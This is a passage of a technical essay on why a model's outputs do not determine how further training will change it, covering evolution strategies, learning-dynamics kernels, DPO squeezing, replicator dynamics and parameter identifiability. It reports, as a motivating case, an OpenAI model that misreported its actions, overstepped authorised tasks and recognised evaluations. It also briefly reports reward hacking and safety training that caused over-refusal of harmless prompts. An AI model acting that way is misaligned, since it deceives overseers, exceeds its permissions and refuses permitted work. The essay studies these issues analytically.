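Biologists call this kind of effect "survival of the flattest". If fitness is the height of a landscape over the possible genotypes, mutations reduce fitness only a little on a broad plateau but a lot on a narrow peak. With enough mutation, a type on the plateau can outcompete one on the peak, even if the peak is higher. The small network can show this stronger effect too. The setting (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) outputs about 0.90 on both tasks and has an error of 0.019. It therefore scores worse than (2, 0.5, 0.5), which has no error, in any test of the unaltered networks. After copying with σ = 0.1, its expected error is 0.055, against 0.085 for (2, 0.5, 0.5). The ranking flips once σ exceeds about 0.06.

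Whether a setting is flat depends on which parameters the noise disturbs. If copying disturbs only b and c, the expected error is 2a²σ², which gives 2σ² for (1, 1, 1), 8σ² for (2, 0.5, 0.5) and 0.5σ² for (0.5, 2, 2), so the last setting now does best. Knowing the parameters would therefore not be enough either. The forecaster would also need to know how copying disturbs them.

An examiner could discover all this by adding noise to copies of each network and testing the copies, but not by asking the unaltered networks more questions. The examiner would measure only outputs, but would need access to the weights to make the copies, and outside evaluators of large models often lack that access.

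### Evolution strategies for language models

Noise of this kind is now part of a method for fine-tuning language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of evolution strategies on all the parameters of models with billions of them. Starting from the current parameters θ, the algorithm makes N copies and adds random noise σεₙ to every parameter of copy n. It scores each copy on the task and converts the scores into Zₙ, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. Then it updates the original:

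θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

Here α sets the step size. The update discards all the copies and adds a weighted sum of their noise to the old model, with positive weights for noise from high-scoring copies and negative weights for noise from low-scoring ones.

Because the Zₙ average to zero, the sum divided by N is the covariance between score and noise across the copies. The update is therefore the selection term of the Price equation, scaled by α, with the parameters as the traits. Frank writes that term as a product Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the parameters in the population and f lists the slope of fitness against each parameter. In evolution strategies the programmer chooses M, normally with equal noise in all directions. Frank also shows that as the population shrinks towards a single point, the slopes in f become the gradient. Evolution strategies with small noise therefore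 come close to gradient training, although they use only scores and never compute a gradient.

The scores come from the disturbed copies, and the undisturbed model's behaviour doesn't determine them. The method improves the average score of the disturbed copies around θ. For the small network, their average error is lowest, among positive settings, where a, b and c all equal √(1 − σ²), which is close to (1, 1, 1) when the noise is small. A run that starts at (2, 0.5, 0.5) will drift there on average, even though the network already answers both tasks perfectly and no test of it would find an error.

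Some evidence points to the same preference in larger networks. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Lehman and co-workers trained a network of nearly 167,000 parameters with evolution strategies and, separately, with a gradient estimated at a single point. Evolution strategies produced networks that were more robust to changes in their parameters.

Evolution strategies have worked well on language models for at least one task, Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per update and tested seven models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Evolution strategies beat the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO on all seven. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0 per cent correct to 60.5, against 32.5 for the best reinforcement-learning run. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model went from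 8.1 per cent to 61.2 with evolution strategies and 51.3 with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning runs separately for each model but used the same settings for all the evolution runs, so the comparison didn't obviously favour their own method. However, it covers only one kind of puzzle.

They also report that their models were less prone to reward hacking, meaning getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is defined. They attribute this mainly to the cloud, because a flaw should be harder to exploit with a whole distribution of models than with one. This fits the flatness argument, since an exploit that works only at precise parameter values would fail once noise is added. Their explanation remains an interpretation, because evolution strategies also differ from reinforcement learning in other ways, such as trying out changes to parameters,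 while reinforcement learning usually tries out different answers.

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to reward a relationship between a model's answer to a question and its answer to a separate question about what it knows. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, doesn't give a gradient across the two separate contexts, but evolution strategies need only a score for the pair. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a version that generates each answer from a copy of the model with different noise. This allows far larger populations, which the paper finds are necessary for training a language model from scratch. It also cites work that applies evolution strategies to low-rank adapters alone. The frozen weights then get no noise, so, as in the network with *a* held fixed, the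 method will favour models that are robust to changes in the adapter, and these need not be the ones that are robust to changes in all the weights.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI publicly made a choice of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the predecessor. In some tests the new model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back.

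Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from acting unsafely or without permission. If more persistent candidate models also tend to overstep more, a developer who selects for persistence will get more overstepping through the selection term alone. OpenAI avoided this by measuring both traits and considering both in its decision.

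An observer would have needed the test results and OpenAI's standards, but not the parameters, to predict the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI plans to keep the base for more reinforcement learning towards future GPT-6 models. GPT-6.1 Astra would then leave descendants despite having a fitness of zero as a product. Their behaviour depends on the alteration term, and the tests measured only the model as it was before that further training.

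OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't make clear whether it grew out of the retained base. According to OpenAI's own summary of the tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show whether the new model is more candid than the shelved one. It would have been wrong to predict that OpenAI would release only a model that matched its predecessor on every measure of honesty.

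GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI had already warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the earlier model's tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

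## How one gradient step changes behaviour

Predicting what further training will do to a finished model requires working out how a change in its parameters changes its outputs. For a single gradient step, the chain rule is enough, but the resulting formula contains a factor that cannot be calculated from behaviour alone.

### From parameters to outputs

Papers on neural networks usually describe training as lowering a loss L, a number that is higher when the outputs are worse. This is the same as raising the score −L. In each step, every parameter θⱼ moves a small distance against the gradient of the loss:

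Δθⱼ = −η ∂L/∂θⱼ

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs f₁, f₂ and so on. Let gᵢ = ∂L/∂fᵢ, the rate at which the loss would rise if output i rose and the others stayed the same. If gᵢ is negative, the loss favours a higher output i. By the chain rule,

Δθⱼ = −η Σᵢ gᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ

When the parameters change a little, output k changes by about

Δfₖ ≈ Σⱼ (∂fₖ/∂θⱼ) Δθⱼ

Substituting the second formula into the third gives

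Δfₖ ≈ −η Σᵢ Kₖᵢ gᵢ, where Kₖᵢ = Σⱼ (∂fₖ/∂θⱼ)(∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ)

In matrix form this is Δf ≈ −ηKg. The approximation leaves out terms of order η², which are negligible if the step is small enough.

The model's outputs and the training data are enough to calculate g, but the kernel K depends on how sensitive each output is to each parameter. Kₖᵢ is large if the same parameters strongly affect outputs k and i in the same direction, and zero if the two outputs depend on separate parameters.

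The kernel takes the place of the genetic covariance matrix G in the breeder's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ. Its off-diagonal entries, like those of G, produce changes that selection didn't favour. A biologist who can't measure G can try using the trait covariances P instead, but a single network offers no such substitute, because its outputs on a given input don't vary and so have no covariances to measure.

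### Training the small network on one task

The three-parameter network answers f₁ = ab to task 1 and f₂ = ac to task 2. The derivatives of f₁ with respect to a, b and c are b, a and 0, and those of f₂ are c, 0 and a. The kernel entries are therefore

K₁₁ = a² + b², K₁₂ = bc, K₂₂ = a² + c²

If the developer trains on task 1 alone, g₂ is zero. The answer to task 1 then changes by −η(a² + b²)g₁ and the answer to task 2 by −ηbc·g₁, so the side effect is bc/(a² + b²) times the intended change.

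| Setting (a, b, c) | a² + b² | bc | Rise in the task 2 answer when the task 1 answer rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.050 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 4.25 | 4 | 0.094 |

All three networks initially answer 1 on both tasks and get the same training, yet the side effect on task 2 is 16 times as large at (0.5, 2, 2) as at (2, 0.5, 0.5). At (2, 0.5, 0.5), b has four times as much effect on the product ab as a does, so the step mostly changes b, which task 2 doesn't use. At (0.5, 2, 2), the step mostly changes a, which also raises the answer to task 2.

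Behaviour puts some limits on the side effect. Every setting that answers 1 to both tasks has the form (t, 1/t, 1/t), which gives a ratio of 1/(1 + t⁴). Someone who had tested the network completely could therefore predict that the untrained answer would rise by less than the trained one, but the ratio could be anything between 0 and 1.

The networks also learn at different speeds. Suppose the target for task 1 is 2 and the loss is half the squared distance from it, so that g₁ = −1 at the start. With η = 0.05, one step raises the trained answer by 0.10 at (1, 1, 1) and by 0.21 at the other two settings.

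More training makes the differences larger. With very small steps on task 1 alone, c doesn't change and a² − b² stays constant. When the trained answer reaches 2, the untrained answer is 1.41 for the network that started at (1, 1, 1), 1.07 for (2, 0.5, 0.5) and 1.86 for (0.5, 2, 2).

### The formula for language models

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, πᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived how one gradient step on a prompt xᵤ with desired answer yᵤ changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt xₒ:

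Δ log π(y | xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors normalisation, similarity and prediction gap.

G, the prediction gap, corresponds to g in the earlier formula. In ordinary supervised training, it is the model's probabilities minus the desired ones. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7, its entry in G is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the entries for the wrong tokens are their probabilities.

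K is the part of the kernel that links the two prompts. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how a push on one logit for xᵤ affects one logit for xₒ.

A equals I − 1πᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones and π is the model's current probabilities. It subtracts from each logit's change the average change across all logits, weighted by π. This is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

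An examiner who can record probabilities can calculate A and, given the training data, G, but needs the parameters to calculate K.

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" for an image of a 9. The two digits look alike, and the kernel entries that connect them are large.

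A language model's response has many tokens, so the formula applies at each position, with the preceding text as part of the prompt. Ren and Sutherland tested the formula's implications on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two small Qwen models. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples and, after every 25 updates, measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

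The desired responses became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them first became more likely and then less. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. On Ren and Sutherland's account, the kernel entries between a response and its paraphrase are large, so training on one initially makes the other more likely too. But the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1, so raising the probability of the desired response also lowers that of the others. As G shrinks, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it.

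Training also kept raising the probability of answering a question with the correct answer to a different question in the training set. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts from another. The explanation is plausible and the curves support it, but they are not a direct test of its central factor, the size of the kernel entries, which Ren and Sutherland inferred from how similar the texts were.

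### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also lower the probability of responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a preferred and a rejected response, and training widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The pairs often come from other models or from people, in which case the model being trained may have assigned both responses a low probability before training.

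Penalising an unlikely response can move probability to the most likely response, even from responses that were not penalised. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, each answer has its own logit, and one large step penalises the third answer. With a step size of 1, the logits change by (0.80, 0.15, −0.95), which are the current probabilities with 1 subtracted from the third. The new probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the unpenalised second answer has lost about two fifths of its probability.

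If the step penalises the top answer instead, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, so both other answers become more likely. The squeezing effect is therefore strongest when the model is already confident and the step penalises a response it would hardly ever have given.

The same thing happened in the language models. During DPO, every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, eventually including the preferred ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the desired responses had risen only from −130 to −90.

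Ren and Sutherland then tried a counterintuitive remedy. Before starting DPO, they trained the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. This made the rejected responses more likely, which should weaken the squeezing. They then gave the same DPO training to this model and to one prepared in the usual way, and compared the two.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate of the altered model, judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
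|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The altered model was slightly worse before DPO and better after it, so someone who knew only the initial win rates would have predicted the wrong winner. But the difference that mattered was behavioural, since anyone who recorded the probabilities of the rejected responses could have seen it. A richer behavioural measurement might have been enough to predict the result here.

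Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, used such a measurement to control training. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and weakened the penalty on rejected responses that already had a low probability under the model. Their method scored 142.6 on a standard image-captioning test, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. They also changed the supervised stage before DPO, so the weaker penalty may not account for the whole gain.

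### Reinforcement learning

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning. Each token in a sampled response contributes a term made of A, K and the difference between that token and the model's current probabilities, and this term is multiplied by the reward for the whole response.

Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. A language model's earlier layers convert the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer, the classifier, converts the features into logits. One part of the kernel comes from training the classifier and depends only on how similar the features of two texts are. The other part comes from training the earlier layers and also depends on the classifier's parameters.

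If no two texts have features that point in opposed directions, the first part raises the sampled token more than any other after a rewarded response, whatever the context. Features in the models Tomihari examined tended to point the same way. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Since a model mostly samples tokens it already gives high probability, rewarding them should make it more confident and its answers less varied.

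To test this, Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to their average. The entropy of the first token, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell with every pass through the data, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style. This agrees with the kernel argument, but a model with a free logit for every token would also tend to become more confident under such rewards.

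Tomihari's other experiment is more relevant to forecasting. He trained only the classifier by reinforcement learning, then trained the whole model in the usual way. The first stage barely improved the reward, but in three runs it made the reward rise faster in the second stage than it did under standard training. Average reward was therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model would learn. The classifier stage must have changed the model's probabilities somewhat, so, unlike the small network, this isn't a case of identical behaviour followed by different learning.

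### When the kernel is known and fixed

The small network shows that behaviour does not always determine a gradient step. The simplest condition under which it does is that the forecaster knows K in advance and K never changes.

This happens in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Tomihari credits Arthur Jacot and co-workers with showing in 2018 that the kernel of such a network converges to a definite value at random initialisation and stays constant during training. A forecaster can then calculate K from the network's design and the distribution of its starting parameters, without looking at the parameters themselves. The forecaster gets g from the current outputs, uses K and g to calculate the next outputs, and repeats this until the end of training. If the loss is half the squared error, the difference between the outputs and their targets after n steps is (I − ηK)ⁿ times the original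 difference.

The three-parameter network is far from this limit. When training starts at (1, 1, 1) and raises the first answer to 2, the side-effect ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.35 because the kernel changes with the parameters.

Large language models are somewhere in between. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked the kernel during safety training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 ordinary ones and 25 harmless ones that only sound harmful, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The kernel similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training.

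The side effect was what we would expect from the formula. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to resist more than 90 per cent of the harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt about hurricanes rose to roughly 10 per cent during the early and middle parts of training.

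Lu and colleagues could not calculate the full kernel for models of this size, so they approximated it and looked only at the first token of the response. They reduced each matrix to a single number for its size and divided that by the corresponding number for a prompt paired with itself. This ratio can stay stable even if the speed of learning changes, or if there are changes in which tokens affect which, so its stability is encouraging but not strong evidence that the kernel is fixed.

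They also intervened before safety training by training the models to represent harmful and merely harmful-sounding prompts differently, which should shrink the kernel entries between them. The same safety training then caused fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping its benefits. The 250 harmful-sounding prompts used in this extra stage came from XSTest, which was also one of the test benchmarks, so the results on the other benchmarks are a fairer test.

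Another check needs no access to parameters. To first order, a plain gradient step on example t changes the loss on example p by −η∇Lₚ·∇Lₜ. This product is the same if the examples are swapped, so training on either should affect the other equally. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned models on single examples and measured the effects on all the others. The effects were roughly symmetric in a small image classifier, but generally not in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

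The asymmetry could mean that the steps were too large for a first-order formula, or that the optimiser scaled each parameter's step separately, as many do. Either way, Δf ≈ −ηKg, which assumes plain gradient steps, doesn't fully describe how that model learned, so a forecaster who relied on it would make mistakes even with the right kernel.

The larger problem is that a stable kernel may still be unknown. For infinitely wide networks, K can be calculated from the network's design, but Lu and colleagues had to measure it using the parameters of the particular model. If K stays stable, one measurement may be enough for a whole training run. A developer could then avoid repeating the measurement, but this doesn't help an outsider who can only ask the model questions.

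### When every response has its own score

Suppose a model answers just one prompt, and each possible response i has its own adjustable score sᵢ. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities πᵢ. Response i earns reward rᵢ, so the average reward is r̄ = Σπᵢrᵢ. The gradient of the average reward with respect to sᵢ is πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this result for games.

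In this setting one version of reinforcement learning reproduces a standard model of evolution. The replicator equation describes a population in which each type grows in proportion to its advantage over the average:

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Learning produces it only if the scores follow the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step moves in the direction that gains the most reward for a given small change in the parameters, while a natural gradient step does the same for a given small change in the probabilities. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) describes the calculation, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes affects the probabilities.

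With free scores, the Fisher matrix F has entries πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on the diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere. Applied to any list of score changes, F subtracts their weighted average and multiplies each result by πᵢ. It therefore turns the list rᵢ − r̄ into πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which is the ordinary gradient. Undoing F gives the natural-gradient update:

dsᵢ/dt = rᵢ − r̄

Under a softmax, each probability πᵢ changes at a rate equal to πᵢ times the difference between its score's rate of change and the average rate. If score i changes at the rate rᵢ − r̄, the average rate is zero, so this gives the replicator equation exactly.

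The plain policy gradient uses dsᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), with an extra πᵢ. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the probabilities then follow

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ[πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − Σⱼ πⱼ²(rⱼ − r̄)]

The plain gradient is very slow to raise the probability of a good response that is currently rare. Suppose there are two responses, one with reward 1 and probability π, the other with reward 0. The replicator equation raises π at the rate π(1 − π), and the plain gradient raises it at the rate 2π²(1 − π)². The plain gradient is half as fast at π = 0.5 and about 50 times slower at π = 0.01, so no single change of step size makes the two agree.

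With three responses, even the direction can differ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, replicator equation | Rate of change, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1 | +0.210 | +0.098 |
| Second | 0.05 | 1 | +0.018 | −0.001 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0 | −0.228 | −0.096 |

The second response is as good as the first and better than average, so it becomes more common under the replicator equation, but the plain gradient makes it less common because the first response's score rises 12 times as fast.

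Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this slowness in matching pennies, where a player wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The plain gradient adapts slowly after the switch because the player's probability of choosing tails has become tiny. An algorithm that corresponds to the discrete-time replicator equation adapts much faster.

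Both equations use only probabilities and rewards, so a forecaster who knew that a model had one free score per response could predict its learning from behaviour under either rule. The natural gradient matters because it gives the same change in probabilities even when several parameters combine to make each score, provided they can still move the scores freely. Under the plain gradient, the change depends on how the parameters combine.

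### How free the scores of real models are

Real language models have far too many possible responses to keep a separate score for each, and all the responses depend on the same parameters. Some forecasts still work reasonably well when they assume that scores can change independently. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats the logits at a single position as free and calculates how a GRPO step will change the entropy there. For each token, it computes πᵢ(H + log πᵢ), where πᵢ is the token's probability and H is the current entropy. Rewarding a token lowers the entropy if this value is above the average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and raises it if the value is below.

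For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, rewarding the first lowers the entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. Wang and colleagues report that the quantity was a reliable guide to entropy in their experiments, and they used it to stop training from making models too confident. The calculation needs only probabilities and rewards, but it leaves out how training on one prompt affects others, which is where the kernel matters most.

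In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model in which a few scores did seem to control everything. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. After training, the model picked each character about half the time.

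They then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B. Training on B had the reverse effect, and the same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

We would expect this if the model had one score for Alice and another for Bob, and training changed only those scores. For such an idealised mixture, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that plain gradient training eventually suppresses every policy that earns less than the best reward. They also prove that if two policies tie for best, the one that starts out more common gains on the other, whereas under the replicator equation the ratio between them would stay the same.

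Even here, a complete record of the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning would not have been enough to predict the collapse on B questions. Another model could have the same probabilities on every question, answering as Alice half the time and as Bob the other half, but use separate parameters to choose a character for each label. Training it on A questions would not change its answers to B questions. The experiment showed that Gemma's choices on the two labels were linked, much as the parameter a links the two answers of the small network.

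### Measuring the natural gradient over both tasks

The natural gradient can remove this dependence on parameters if it takes account of every input. In the three-parameter network, let the size of a step be the total squared change in the two answers, Δf₁² + Δf₂². The step changes the loss by about g₁Δf₁ + g₂Δf₂. For a fixed total size, the loss falls fastest if each answer moves in proportion to −g. The network can make any small pair of changes in its answers as long as a isn't zero, so the result is

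Δf ≈ −ηg

The result no longer depends on the kernel. If training on task 1 raises the first answer by 0.1, the second stays at 1 to first order in all three settings. At (1, 1, 1), the step raises a by 0.033 and b by 0.067, and lowers c by 0.033 to cancel the effect of a on task 2. The new answers are 1.102 and 0.999. At (0.5, 2, 2), the step raises a by 0.024 and b by 0.103, and lowers c by 0.097. The new answers are 1.102 and 0.998.

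The cancellation happens only because the measure of step size includes task 2. A developer whose training data all come from task 1 might reasonably measure Δf₁² alone and take the smallest parameter change that produces the desired result. The three networks would then learn task 1 at the same speed, but their side effects would be the original 0.050, 0.006 and 0.094.

The full calculation is infeasible for a large language model. For a model with a billion parameters, the Fisher matrix has a billion rows and columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. The measure would also have to cover every prompt on which the forecaster wanted to predict side effects, and deployed models receive prompts that nobody listed in advance.

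*Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO, another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, follows the replicator equation in continuous time if the algorithm's estimates of future reward are exact. But the result treats the probabilities in each situation as adjustable independently of those in other situations. In a language model they share parameters, so adjusting them in one situation can change them in others.

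PPO and GRPO take ordinary gradient steps and add safeguards on behaviour. They stop rewarding changes in a response's probability beyond a set range, and developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Both safeguards usually apply to the training prompts. They resemble the small network's natural gradient with task 2 left out, so they can limit changes in behaviour on those prompts, but the size of the side effects elsewhere still depends on the parameters.

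## Which differences between parameters behaviour can reveal

A gradient step depends on the parameters through the kernel. Someone who sees only the outputs could still predict the step if the outputs determined the parameters, or at least everything about them that the kernel depends on.

A property is identifiable if the available observations would determine it uniquely. When the observations are complete, all parameter settings that produce the same function must have the same value of the property (Konda, 2026, *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*). In the three-parameter network, whose answers are ab and ac, the ratio b/c is identifiable because it equals the first answer divided by the second. But a is not identifiable, because the settings (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) give the same answers.

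Two networks can be "the same" in three senses, from the strictest to the loosest:

- Their parameters are equal up to a symmetry.
- They behave the same on every input.
- They behave the same on the inputs that somebody tested.

Each sense implies those below it. An evaluator has to reason upwards, first from test results to behaviour in general and then from behaviour to parameters, and either inference can fail.

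### Recovering a network from its outputs

Mathematicians have studied this question most thoroughly for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The next layer multiplies this output by its own weights.

Every such network has two symmetries. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number t and dividing its outgoing weights by t. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) and 6 × max(0, x − 2) are the same function. The small network's symmetry is of the second kind, where a is the incoming weight and b and c are the outgoing weights.

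The graph of 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. The position of the kink gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and the slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. The graph does not determine either weight separately.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. With many inputs, the kink of a first-layer unit is a flat surface. A later unit's kink bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's kink, and the angle of the bend reveals the weight between the two units. They proved that the kinks determine the number of units in each layer and the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to swapping and rescaling units. The proof covers almost all networks in which the kinks of every two connected units cross and each region between kinks has its own linear formula. Their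 algorithm, which only queries the network, recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of the two-layer networks.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered networks with one output whose layers have at least two units each and never get wider from input to output. For every such design, they constructed a network whose function is shared, apart from degenerate cases, only by networks of the same design that are swapped and rescaled copies of it. This shows that parameters can be recovered from the function, up to swapping and rescaling, for some networks of each design, but not that this is possible for a typical one. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions that can be checked for two given networks. If both satisfy them and compute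 the same function, their parameters are equal up to swapping and rescaling.

Other networks have further symmetries, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick call hidden (*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, 2023). For example, a unit whose total is negative for every possible input always outputs 0, so small changes to its weights don't change the network's behaviour. They proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, the parameter settings without hidden symmetries occupy a positive volume. But in any design with at least one hidden layer, the settings with hidden symmetries also occupy a positive volume.

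To estimate how common each kind is, Grigsby and colleagues used the functional dimension, which *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) introduced. It counts the independent ways in which tiny parameter changes can alter the function. They drew 5,000 random starting parameter settings for each of several network designs and counted how many reached the maximum functional dimension. They take reaching the maximum as a sign that a network has no hidden symmetries.

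| Width of the input and hidden layers | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Behaviour determines the parameters of many shallow networks up to swapping and rescaling, but it rarely does so at depth 6. These networks are tiny and untrained, so the results provide little evidence about large models.

Some parameter differences that behaviour cannot reveal don't matter for predicting the course of training. A unit that never switches on has no effect on the outputs, and its weights have zero gradient. Two networks that differ only in those weights will learn identically, at least until training changes the earlier layers enough to switch the unit on.

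### Attention

Language models are usually transformers, which combine ordinary layers with attention layers, each containing one or more heads. For each token, a head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It compares queries with keys to determine how much information each token takes from the others. The comparison depends on these matrices only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that transforming the queries by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the function unchanged, provided the keys are transformed to compensate.

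In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) counts the redundancy that arises because a head's queries and keys can be transformed together without changing its output. With one full-sized head, half of the query and key parameters are redundant. With H heads that divide the same width among them, the share is 1/(2H). A layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads has 33.6 million query and key parameters, of which about 524,000, or 1.6 per cent, are redundant. Many current models also use rotary position embeddings, which encode word order in the comparison between queries and keys. These embeddings rule out most of the transformations, but Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that rescaling a head's queries and keys in opposite directions still leaves the output unchanged.

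It is harder to tell whether a deep attention network has further redundancies. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still described the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. Konda has since solved part of it, for networks that consist only of single-head attention layers. Except in special cases, the function such a network computes fixes each layer's query–key product, expressed in terms of the original inputs, and the combined effect of all the value matrices, which determine what information the tokens pass on. The exceptions include networks in which one layer makes all the token vectors identical. The query–key comparisons in later layers then don't affect the output, so no test can reveal them.

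Konda's theorem doesn't cover multiple attention heads, skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it) or the masks that stop a model from using later tokens, all of which language models normally have. The theorem also recovers only products of matrices, whereas gradient training changes the individual matrices.

A language model's behaviour constrains its internal features but doesn't determine the kernel. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two non-degenerate models behave identically, their final-layer features are related by an invertible affine map (an invertible linear transformation plus a shift). Such a map can stretch the features in some directions and shrink them in others, which changes the kernel by changing the similarities between texts.

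### Which symmetries matter for training

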